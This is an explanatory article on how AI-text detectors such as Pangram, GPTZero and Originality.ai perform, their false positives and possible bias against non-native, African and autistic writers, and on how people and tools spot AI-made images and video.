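A teacher who pastes an essay into a detector may get the result "98% AI-generated". Schnell asks whether the 98% is the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI writing.

Pangram's headline figure is the share of the text it attributes to AI. According to the documentation for version 3.1, the software splits a document into segments and gives each one a label, a score from 0 to 1 for the level of AI involvement, and a confidence level of high, medium or low. If one of four equal segments gets the AI label, the headline figure should be 25%. A result of "100% AI" means that the detector attributed the whole text to AI. It is not the probability that the student cheated, which also depends on how common cheating is in the class.

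The score for AI involvement is also easy to misread as a probability. In version 3.3, scores up to 0.25 mean human-written, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher AI-generated (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.3*). A score of 0.6 therefore means that a model seems to have contributed moderately to the wording, not that there is a 60% chance that a model wrote the text.

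### The early record

OpenAI released its own detector in early 2023 and withdrew it the same year because of its low accuracy. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 14 tools, including OpenAI's. Nine researchers each supplied six documents: one they had written in English, one they had written in another language and machine-translated, two by ChatGPT, and two by ChatGPT that a person or a program had then altered.

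No tool gave a clearly correct verdict on as many as 80% of the 54 documents. Turnitin did best with 76%, and OpenAI's tool got 54%. OpenAI's tool classified all nine documents that people had written in English as human, but it identified only 9 of the 18 unaltered ChatGPT documents. GPTZero reported that three of the nine English human documents might include parts written by AI. On average, the tools classified 94% of the documents that people had written in English as human, but only 69% of the human-written documents that had been translated.

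The test also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. A tool called Content at Scale did not clearly identify any of the ChatGPT documents, yet it scored 33% because it cleared all 18 human-written documents. If 50 of the 54 documents had been human-written, it could have scored 93% by behaving the same way.

### Epoch AI's test of June 2026

Detectors had improved greatly by June 2026, when the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. All dated from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have contributed to any of them.

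Epoch AI then had three leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write two passages for each author. For one, the model received five of the author's real passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. For the other, it received only a short instruction on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 passages of each kind. The researchers removed titles and headings so that the detectors had to judge the prose.

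| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| – fiction (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| – blogs (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| – scientific papers (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Originality.ai's 19 false positives are 4% of the human passages. Sixteen of them were fiction, about one in ten of the fiction passages. The other two detectors flagged none. GPTZero's result is notable because Epoch AI describes the detector as still relying on perplexity and burstiness, the approach Emi and Spero had criticised.

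These zeros are consistent with a true false positive rate of about 0.6%, or even higher, because each author supplied five passages and the passages were therefore not fully independent. If 3% of authors had a style that reliably triggered a flag, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them was among the 99. The authors were also experienced writers whose work was already online, and detector companies can easily collect such writing for training, so the result is less informative about a student's essay.

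The detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and more than half of these misses were scientific papers. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini, or 48%. With so few passages, the true rate could be from about a third to about two thirds. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss because a model had written every word of these passages. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

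So a verdict of "human" on a scientific passage is weak evidence that no model wrote it in imitation of someone. Giving a model five samples is also a milder form of imitation than fine-tuning, and Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned imitations described earlier.

### Old and recent abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 came from 2013–15, before tools like ChatGPT, and 336 from 2023–25. The researchers also had a Gemini model rewrite each abstract to improve its prose, and write a new one from the article. They counted a text as flagged if it scored 0.5 or higher.

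| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten by the model, 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Rewritten by the model, 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstract by the model, 2013–15 | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| New abstract by the model, 2023–25 | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The first row matches Epoch AI's result for the same two detectors. Karr and colleagues also tested a general language model, GPT-5 Nano, which flagged 46.7% of the original abstracts from 2013–15 as AI-written. Someone who pastes a story into a chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it may get a similarly unreliable answer.

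The flags on recent abstracts are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors used a language model, so Karr and colleagues do not call them false positives. Many of these flags are probably correct. The detectors flagged none of the older abstracts, so academic style alone did not trigger them, and the excess-vocabulary studies described earlier suggest that many authors were using language models by the time the recent abstracts were written.

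Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology ones. Part of the gap may come from the detector, since when the same model rewrote abstracts from both fields, Pangram flagged 92% of the theology rewrites and 74% of the chemistry ones. That difference is much too small to explain the whole gap. Either theologians used AI more often than chemists, or something in recent theological prose raises scores in a way that older prose did not. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with many long words and academic terms tended to score higher, but they pooled originals and rewrites, so the pattern may not hold for human writing alone.

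They concluded that scores should not be used on their own as evidence of misconduct. FICS Research's *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026) describes a University of Florida study for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that similarly found commercial detectors too unreliable for judging academic cases.

### AI-assisted text

It is unclear whether a detector should flag text that expresses a person's ideas in a model's words, as in the middle rows of the table. Karr and colleagues use their rewritten abstracts to represent the AI help that many guidelines permit, so they consider it a mistake to flag them. But their instructions let the model reword freely, and they acknowledge that the changes went beyond confirmed grammar correction. A college that bans all AI use would consider these flags correct.

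They also reduced each score to flagged or not flagged. Since version 3.0, introduced in December 2025, Pangram's detector has had separate categories for lightly and moderately AI-assisted text (Pangram, 2025). Some of the 80% might have received one of those labels instead of a plain "AI-generated". A teacher who reads only a total percentage could miss the distinction.

Pangram distinguishes two kinds of mixed authorship. In the first, a person writes some sentences and a model writes others, so a detector can look for the boundary between them. In the second, a model has edited the whole text, so every sentence is partly the work of both. Pangram 3.0 scores the second kind by how heavily the model edited the text.

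Intermediate labels help, but detectors confuse them more often than the labels at either extreme. *MixDetect*, a research detector that estimates which words a model changed, reached an average F1 score of 0.916 when sorting texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes and describes the middle two, low and high AI involvement, as ambiguous. Most of its detector's improvement came from confusing these two classes less often. A rule that allows AI polishing but nothing more depends on telling them apart.

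A detector without intermediate labels can do far worse. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) tested Originality.ai on 400 Arabic articles that people had written in 2020 or earlier. Originality.ai classified 92% of them as human-written. The researchers then had language models polish about 10% of each article without changing its meaning. Originality.ai classified only 12% of the versions polished by Mistral or Gemma-3 as human-written.

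Pangram's own figures, listed in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, show version 4 labelling 0.01% of AI-polished human writing as fully AI-generated, down from 0.18% for earlier versions. Those tests used products such as Grammarly, which may change a text less than the model in Karr's study did. Saha and colleagues found a higher rate, about 3%, for commercial detectors in their hardest test.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional human editing and found that the edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. The changes were large enough to matter for 7 of the 13 detectors.

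### Contradictory verdicts on one essay

*I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* describes how a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI for a passage about the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. The detector Pangram labelled the passage, about 300 words long, 100% AI-written with high confidence. DeBoer denied using AI, bought a licence and submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram labelled it 100% human-written, also with high confidence. When he split the flagged passage into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled them human too.

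Readers have only deBoer's word that he wrote the passage himself, but either the verdict on the whole essay was wrong because a model wrote the passage, or the verdict on the passage was wrong because he wrote it.

He also took 239 words he had written in 2017 and added 71 by ChatGPT. The correct AI share was 23%, but Pangram reported 100%. One of Pangram's founders explained in a comment that version 3.3 worked on segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and gave a whole segment one label if it showed major signs of AI writing. The 310-word text may therefore have been a single segment, which could only score 0% or 100%.

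Segment size alone does not explain why the full essay scored zero. A 5,000-word essay would have at least 14 segments, so one flagged segment should have produced a score of a few percent. According to Pangram's announcement of version 3.0, the detector judges each segment in the context of the longer document, so the same words can get different labels in different surroundings. The segments may also have begun and ended in different places. The founder agreed that a 100% result on a 5,000-word essay should carry much more weight than one on a single paragraph, and said the company was still working out how to convey this to users.

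An accuser can unintentionally exploit this instability. DeBoer estimated that he had published about 1,200 posts of roughly 15 paragraphs each since ChatGPT's release, or 18,000 paragraphs in all. If Pangram wrongly flagged one paragraph in 10,000, it would flag about two of his. At 0.02%, the rate in Pangram's technical report for texts of 50 to 99 words, it would flag about four. Someone who checked every paragraph would probably find some flagged even if DeBoer had written them all himself, and might show readers only those.

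Verdicts can also change with software updates. A correction to Pangram 3.3 on 18 May 2026 altered up to 3% of its predictions, according to Masrour and colleagues, and another update that month changed how it split documents longer than 450 words. In 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues saw one tool rate a document as low risk and then, five days later, as high risk. A screenshot of a verdict is hard to check unless it shows the detector's version and the exact text.

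### The dispute over Pangram

Pangram's errors matter more than those of most detectors because so many people rely on it. Publishing houses use it to vet manuscripts, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), and the newsletter platform Substack has partnered with Pangram to let readers scan posts. Pangram claims that version 4 wrongly flags about one human document in 24,000 and catches 99.66% of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

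Pangram's defenders can cite outside tests as well as the company's own. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes a 2025 University of Chicago study that found "essentially zero" errors of either kind on medium-length to long passages. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, argues that public complaints about Pangram tend to turn out to be weak when someone checks them. One person said Pangram had flagged papers she wrote in 2016 or earlier, but she did not link to them. Another user found that the flagged text was an abstract of about 200 words, and Whitcomb suggests it was newer than the complainant had said. In another case, Spero publicly asked a critic why he had altered the results page in a screenshot, and the critic's post has since disappeared.

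Whitcomb also ran Pangram on 80,000 words of his own writing, and it flagged nothing. Most of the text came from two science fiction novels that he wrote years before ChatGPT and never released. Pangram could not have trained on them, so this avoids the main weakness of tests on published work. Whitcomb acknowledges that the test covers only one writer's style.

The shortage of proven errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A text from 2015 is easy to attribute to a person, but someone who writes an essay without AI in 2026 usually can't prove it, so a false positive on that essay would remain disputed. Some false positives may also never become public. The Week quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so that it wouldn't flag them. If Pangram wrongly flagged one of his drafts, readers would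 see only the rewritten version.

DeBoer deliberately tried to produce a false positive, and within about 15 minutes he had written a 100-word paragraph that Pangram labelled 100% AI. Pangram's founder replied that people can fool any classifier on purpose, for example by painting a fake stop sign for a driverless car, and that the company should count such cases separately from errors on ordinary writing. DeBoer answers that the exercise shows which surface features the detector responds to, and that some people naturally write that way. His paragraph doesn't show how many people do. Tests on large, varied collections of human writing can measure that, and so far they have found very few.

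In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) criticizes Pangram for publishing case studies that report only one kind of error, which means little without the other. In one of them, version 4 flagged none of 25,996 student essays. Bender considers a perfect score a warning sign because it often means that test material was in the training data. Masrour and colleagues similarly warn that developers can easily train on public benchmarks. Epoch AI's test answers part of this criticism, because it measured both kinds of error with the same settings and Pangram still flagged no human passages.

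Bender's main concern is the use of a general accuracy figure to settle who wrote a particular text. Such a figure is an average over a test collection and can hide large differences. According to Masrour and colleagues, Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.02% of English academic writing but 0.49% of poetry, about 25 times as much. They also warn that false positives are more common in lists, instructions and formulaic writing. The rate for academic writing is therefore the wrong one for judging a poem, and even the rate for poetry is an average over poets with different styles.

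Bender also criticises a Pangram case study headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", because its only evidence is Pangram's scores for the stories. If the detector had misclassified one of them, the case study would look the same. Emi and Spero's 2024 report "strongly" discourages using the software as the "sole arbiter" in cases of academic integrity and plagiarism, and recommends combining it with other evidence.

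## Whether text detectors treat some writers unfairly

Step 3 of an accuser's argument requires knowing how often human writing by people like the accused looks machine-made. A detector's published false positive rate measures this only for the people whose writing the testers used. Epoch AI's rates, for example, are based on writing by established authors.

Error rates also depend on the kind of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used detectors to estimate how much of the web contains AI text. On university and government sites, an open version of Pangram made fewer false positives than Binoculars, a free research detector, but on commercial sites it made more. The researchers therefore estimated a separate false positive rate for each combination of detector, language, type of site and page length, using pages from before 2022 as examples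 of human writing.

### Essays by learners of English in 2023

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from Liang and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Schnell describes. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, although people had written all of them. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

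*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the same detectors flagged only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about age 13). The TOEFL writers were Chinese students, and a teacher who applied the American rate to them would have underestimated their risk of a false flag by a factor of 12.

Liang and colleagues traced much of the gap to perplexity. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and rely on familiar constructions, which makes their writing more predictable and lowers its perplexity. Detectors that treated low perplexity as a sign of AI were therefore more likely to flag their writing. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

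These detectors date from early 2023 and are now outdated, so 61.3% is not an estimate for any current product. The comparison also has a weakness, because Chinese students taking a language test and American 13-year-olds differ in age, topic and purpose as well as first language, and any of these could affect a detector's score.

### Mistakes can make writing look more human

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the perplexity measurement with a newer language model and found the same pattern in English. The TOEFL essays had an average perplexity of about 12, and the American essays about 20. The pattern was reversed in Czech, where essays by 450 learners of the language had a perplexity of about 32 and essays by 450 Czech schoolchildren about 24.

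Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias against learners of Czech in any of the three types of detector they tested. The likely reason is that learners' small vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, while their misspelt words and wrong endings make it less so. Czech has many more word endings than English, so learners have more chances to make mistakes.

One of the researchers' own detectors seemed biased at first, flagging 48% of the learners' essays and 28% of the schoolchildren's. But the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, and the detector had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of human writing. When the researchers substituted ordinary spaces, it flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays, more than the learners', which shows that the way files are prepared can create a gap between two groups.

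### The same manuscripts before and after editing

*Style as a Confound*, published in August 2026, avoids comparing different groups of people by comparing the same texts before and after editing. Its records come from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English and employs one of the three researchers. Between 2018 and 2025, native English speakers edited 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, mostly academic papers and application essays. The editors had to preserve the author's meaning and could use AI tools only to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation. The typical edit added or deleted text equal to about 17.5% of the original.

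The researchers scored both versions of each manuscript with 13 publicly available detectors. If a detector responded only to who had written the text, human editing should have changed its scores little. The table gives results for some of the detectors on the 104,752 manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as human-written.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
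|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |

MAGE would have been less likely to falsely flag an author who paid for editing, but LastDE+ would have been more likely to. MAGE and RADAR learned from examples of human and machine text, and they mostly rated edited writing as more human. Detectors that measure predictability directly, such as Entropy, tended to rate it as more machine-like. This fits the Czech result, since an editor who corrects mistakes makes a text more predictable. Heavier editing generally had a larger effect. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth.

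The researchers judged the changes by effect size, which is the average change in score divided by the typical variation in that change. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Seven of the 13 detectors had an effect of at least 0.2, and the largest was 0.45. But three of these seven, including Entropy, flagged nearly every manuscript before and after editing, so their score changes rarely changed the verdict.

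The rates are nearly 100% partly because the researchers converted each detector's output to the same scale and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for academic writing. The changes between versions are therefore more informative than the rates. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot measure a gap between native and non-native speakers, and it did not test Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin.

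### Commercial detectors and learners of English

Al Ali and colleagues tested a current commercial detector, Plagramme, on Liang's essays. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is less than half the 48% rate of the best detector in 2023, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to the essays' predictability, so perplexity probably does not explain the remaining errors.

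The makers of the better-known detectors report almost no gap. In November 2026 GPTZero announced that version 5.0 had flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays. It also flagged none of 13,461 texts by non-native writers in five other collections. GPTZero's announcement compares the three companies' published false positive rates on three of those collections:

| Detector | Date of test | Non-native writers | Native writers |
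|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero 5.0 | November 2026 | 0 of 5,527 | 0 of 4,097 |
| Pangram | May 2026 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Turnitin | October 2023 | 1.4% | 1.3% |

These are the companies' own tests, and the TOEFL essays have been public since 2023, so a developer could have trained on them. Pangram also reports no false positives on these essays and says its training data includes non-native English. That is a sensible way to reduce bias, but it makes testing on unseen writing more important. GPTZero's strongest evidence is a test on 10,402 American school essays that it kept out of training. It flagged none of them, including 914 by learners of English and 1,172 by students with disabilities.

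The comparison of the three companies includes only texts of at least 300 words. Turnitin has acknowledged a "slightly higher-than-comfortable" false positive rate on shorter submissions. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) says Turnitin also reported that the gap between native and non-native writers was significant only below 300 words. The table is therefore little reassurance to a learner who submits a 200-word answer.

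Some independent research still finds a gap. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 detection systems, taken together, labeled essays by learners of English as machine-written more often. It also cites an audit in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human texts for machine-made, while one commercial detector could still catch AI text with false positives limited to 0.5%. Whether learners are treated unfairly therefore depends on which detector their school uses, and a combined result for many systems can hide large differences between them.

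Chambers and Kelley looked for a similar bias against autistic writers, some of whom say that people and detectors mistake their formal style for a machine's. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words to remove the effect of length, it flagged 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic. Results from a 2019 detector also may not apply to current products.

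### The dispute over African English

In 2026 the debate about fairness turned to African writers. Pan-African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* (2026), published in August, argues that schools in former British colonies such as Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana taught generations of students to write correct, formal and well-structured English, and that language models learned from similar prose. An American editor may therefore find a Nigerian graduate's sentences suspiciously polished when she is writing the English she learned at school. Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reports that Simbarashe Kundizeza, the Zimbabwean winner of the 2026 Caine Prize, denied using AI and suggested that it is biased against African writers.

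In the 2025 essay *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, a writer describes spending days on a proposal and then being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch". He accepts that there is some basis for comparing his prose to ChatGPT's, because both tend to use structured, balanced sentences.

The schooling argument could be right about human readers, like his accuser, but wrong about detectors. Readers who don't use language models for writing, like four of the nine in Russell and colleagues' experiment, could easily mistake formal African English for machine writing. A detector trained on millions of examples might use quite different features.

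A blogger called Cremieux tested whether this argument holds for Pangram. If the formal English that African schools taught long before ChatGPT triggers the detector, Pangram should also flag old articles. According to Whitcomb, Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles that the Pan-African Review had published before 2024, and it flagged none. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and much more sharply in 2025 and 2026. Whitcomb also points out that Pangram labelled the August article 100% AI-generated. That label cannot settle the dispute, because the article's author, Timi Olagunju, argues that detectors mislabel this kind of formal English. The old articles are better evidence because most of them predate ChatGPT.

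The check would be misleading if Pangram had trained on the magazine's old articles as examples of human writing, because it could then recognise those articles without being able to recognise new ones in the same style. Cremieux raised this with Spero, who replied that Pangram had not trained on the magazine. Outsiders cannot verify his answer because they cannot inspect the training data.

A separate experiment makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation. For *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the moderator of a romance book community bought 45 old books that did not seem to exist in digital form, cut off their spines and scanned them. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and labelled four of them AI or AI-assisted. In all four, the AI software that converted the scans into text had invented tables, one of them in Chinese on a blank page. Pangram made no errors on the books'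 real text, although it probably had no digital copies to memorise. The experiment did not test African English, however.

The check of 150 articles is good evidence against the claim that Pangram routinely flags formal African prose, but much weaker evidence that the false positive rate is as low as Pangram says. As with the 150 human articles in Russell and colleagues' experiment, finding no errors is compatible with a true rate of 2%, hundreds of times the rate the company claims for version 4. The articles in this check also came from a single magazine, so they may not represent fiction, student essays or business letters.

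Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a reason to test those other kinds of writing. The company says its detector works best on less formulaic text of a kind common in online training collections. School compositions from Nigeria or Zimbabwe may be more formulaic and less common in those collections. *BAID* (2025), a collection of texts for measuring bias in detectors, covers African American, Singaporean and Standard American English but no variety from Africa.

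The rise in flags since 2024 is harder to interpret than the absence of earlier flags. More contributors may have used AI, either to write whole articles or to polish their own drafts. Some may also have picked up chatbots' writing habits from reading, though that effect is probably smaller. Changes in schooling can't explain such a sudden rise.

Even if a detector has the same error rate for all writers, its use can be unfair if some writers are checked more often than others. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one story in 10,000, whoever wrote it. If suspicious readers check every story by African authors and only a tenth of the stories by others, an honest African author is ten times as likely to face a false accusation. Bender argues that the larger issue is racism, and that Black authors have to prove their credibility to impossible standards. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in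 which Black teenagers in the United States were twice as likely as white and Latino teenagers to report being falsely accused of using AI. The survey cannot show whether detectors or teachers were responsible.

### A test that could settle the question

To test whether detectors are biased against African English, researchers would need African writing that is certainly human and that no detector company could have trained on. Handwritten exam essays from before November 2022 would be ideal, because they come directly from the schooling at issue. Unpublished manuscripts and old competition entries would cover fiction. People would need to transcribe the handwritten texts, because AI transcription can add machine-made passages, as it did in the scanned books.

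The researchers would then need texts by writers elsewhere, matched for date, genre, length and amount of editing. They would have to prepare both sets in the same way, so that a hidden character could not create a false difference between the groups. They would run fixed versions of several detectors on both sets and publish the results separately for each country and genre. They should also include machine-written imitations of both groups' writing, because a detector that never flagged anything would otherwise look fair.

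The samples would have to be large. If a detector flagged none of 3,000 texts by different African writers, researchers could be fairly confident that its false positive rate was below about 0.1%. Showing that the rate was as low as one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 texts. Because human English may have changed since 2022, a smaller set of new essays written under supervision, without access to AI, would show whether the older results still hold.

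## Signs of machine-made images and video

Artists, like writers, face accusations of using AI, and their accusers also start by looking for signs of it. A picture can offer stronger evidence than a story because it may show something impossible, such as a photographed hand with six fingers, while a phrase can only be unusual. But such obvious errors are becoming rarer, and people also draw things that could not exist.

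### Visible signs

Viewers commonly look for the following signs. The examples are invented.

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Hands | Two fingers merge, or there is a sixth. |
| Lettering | A shop sign has misspelt or backwards words. |
| Lighting | Two people in the same street cast shadows in different directions. |
| Repeated texture | The same clump of leaves appears several times in a hedge. |
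| Impossible anatomy | An arm behind a chair belongs to nobody. |
| Surface finish | Everyone's skin looks like wax. |

A badly drawn hand may be a beginner's work, and waxy skin can come from heavy retouching of a real photo. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on media that people had reported as suspicious. Their staff could label an image fake on appearance alone only if it had at least three such signs. For video, they relied mainly on the mouth. Lips that roughly follow the words without forming each sound crisply suggest that AI altered the footage, but lips completely out of time with the sound may only mean that someone dubbed it.

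Early image models often got hands and lettering wrong, but current ones make these mistakes much less often. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) reports that newer generators leave fewer visible errors and produce more coherent textures and fine details.

The signs have faded more in some generators' images than in others. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as pictures of damaged parcels and spoiled food. They had a language model describe each photograph and gave the descriptions to six image generators. Viewers recognised 93% of the images by Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic and 83% of those by Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0. They recognised only 53% of those by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, 51% by Flux-2-Max and 49% by Google's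 Gemini-3-Pro-Image, about the rate expected from guessing.

The signs that remain are often small. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people involved in disputes over commissioned art in a Chinese online community. One accuser pointed to a braided chain that broke off where it met a string of beads. Others still cited extra fingers, warped eyelashes and contradictory lighting. The interviewees acknowledged that accusers had wrongly flagged human art in some styles that resemble AI images.

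Knowing about a sign may also make people distrust genuine pictures. Viewers in Tan and colleagues' study called 71% of the fake receipts synthetic, but also 51% of the real ones, the highest share for real photographs in any category. They may have learned to be suspicious of lettering.

### Expert signs

An expert sign is an error that only a specialist in the subject would see. For example, a botanist might notice that a plant in a picture has the leaves of one species and the petals of another. Developers often tune image models on people's ratings of quality and beauty, and raters cannot mark down an error they don't notice, so expert signs may last longer than obvious errors such as extra fingers.

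*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic detectors with members of the public, professional artists and 13 artists experienced in spotting AI images. The artists looked for inconsistent technique and flaws in a picture's logic or composition. They did much better than the public, and the experienced artists did best of the three groups of people. However, the experienced artists often took a human artist's mistakes or limited skill as evidence of AI, so they produced more false positives than the best detector, and beginners are at particular risk of being misjudged by them.

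Experts can see some signs only in the working files. Shen and colleagues' interviewees described a file that stored parts of a drawing in separate layers and contained a highly finished element with no rough painting underneath.

Specialist knowledge can also explain why a real picture looks fake. In an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers, the image that players misjudged most often was a real photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, in which a helicopter's rotor blades seem frozen in mid-air. Only 12.6% of answers about it were right. A photographer would know that a fast shutter has this effect.

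### How well people do

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements that 12,500 people made in one week of August 2024 in "Real or Not", a quiz that showed each player 15 images. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. The published counts imply that they called about 40% of the real photographs AI-made. Only three of the more than 1,000 images fooled over 80% of players, and all three were real.

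Later studies give very different figures, partly because they used different pictures:

- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose 120 difficult cases, and 165 people got 54% right. Repeated attempts helped little.
- Tan and colleagues' 136 viewers got 64.8% right. They called 65.4% of the synthetic images synthetic, but also 35.8% of the real ones.
- In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. According to Kellogg Insight, more than 50,000 people took part.
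- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report that 1,667 adults got 85% right on portraits. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. The AI portraits dated from July 2025.

In Tan and colleagues' test, synthetic images were judged "synthetic" only about 1.8 times as often as real images were. That likelihood ratio is as weak as the one for finding the word "these" in an abstract.

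The 2025 study also found that viewers recognised some AI images almost every time, because one obvious error was enough, but no real photograph was recognised as real more than 92% of the time. A real photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real, so a person accused of faking one may have nothing in the picture to point to.

Kellogg Insight reports that people judged more accurately when they looked for longer. But Tan and colleagues found that 61% of the slowest fifth of answers were correct, compared with 72% of the fastest fifth. Both can be true, because people take longer over the images they find hardest.

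People do no better with video. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. The viewers got 62.5% right in November 2025, and on average they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high. In a smaller test, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 people recognised 79% of AI clips made from a still image, but only 43% of those made from a written description. They mistook 36% of real clips for AI.

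### How image detectors work

Automatic detectors can use traces that viewers cannot see. Many generators produce a small, compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it. Enlarging applies the same calculation across the whole picture, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different widths, shows this pattern as bright spikes. Thakur and colleagues explain that these spikes were common with generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators until about 2021. They are subtler with diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

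Noise is another clue. A camera's sensor adds slight random variation to every photograph, while the variation in a generated image may be too smooth or change oddly between regions. Noise is less useful for checking digital paintings, since they never passed through a camera.

Some detectors use a diffusion model to test whether it could have made a picture. The best-known method, DIRE, has three steps:

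1. Use the model in reverse to turn the picture into noise.
2. Have the model rebuild the picture from that noise.
3. Measure the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version.

An image model tends to rebuild its own pictures more accurately than real photographs, because its pictures contain only detail that it can produce. DIRE, a detection method that uses this difference, worked badly on art in a test by Ha and colleagues. One published version flagged 99% of the human artworks as AI-generated, and another missed 67% of the AI images. The researchers attributed this to DIRE's training on bedrooms, faces and a general photograph collection.

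Other detectors classify images by general features instead of a particular trace. Engineers often use CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers describing its content and style. They then train a classifier on those numbers, much as they do with text.

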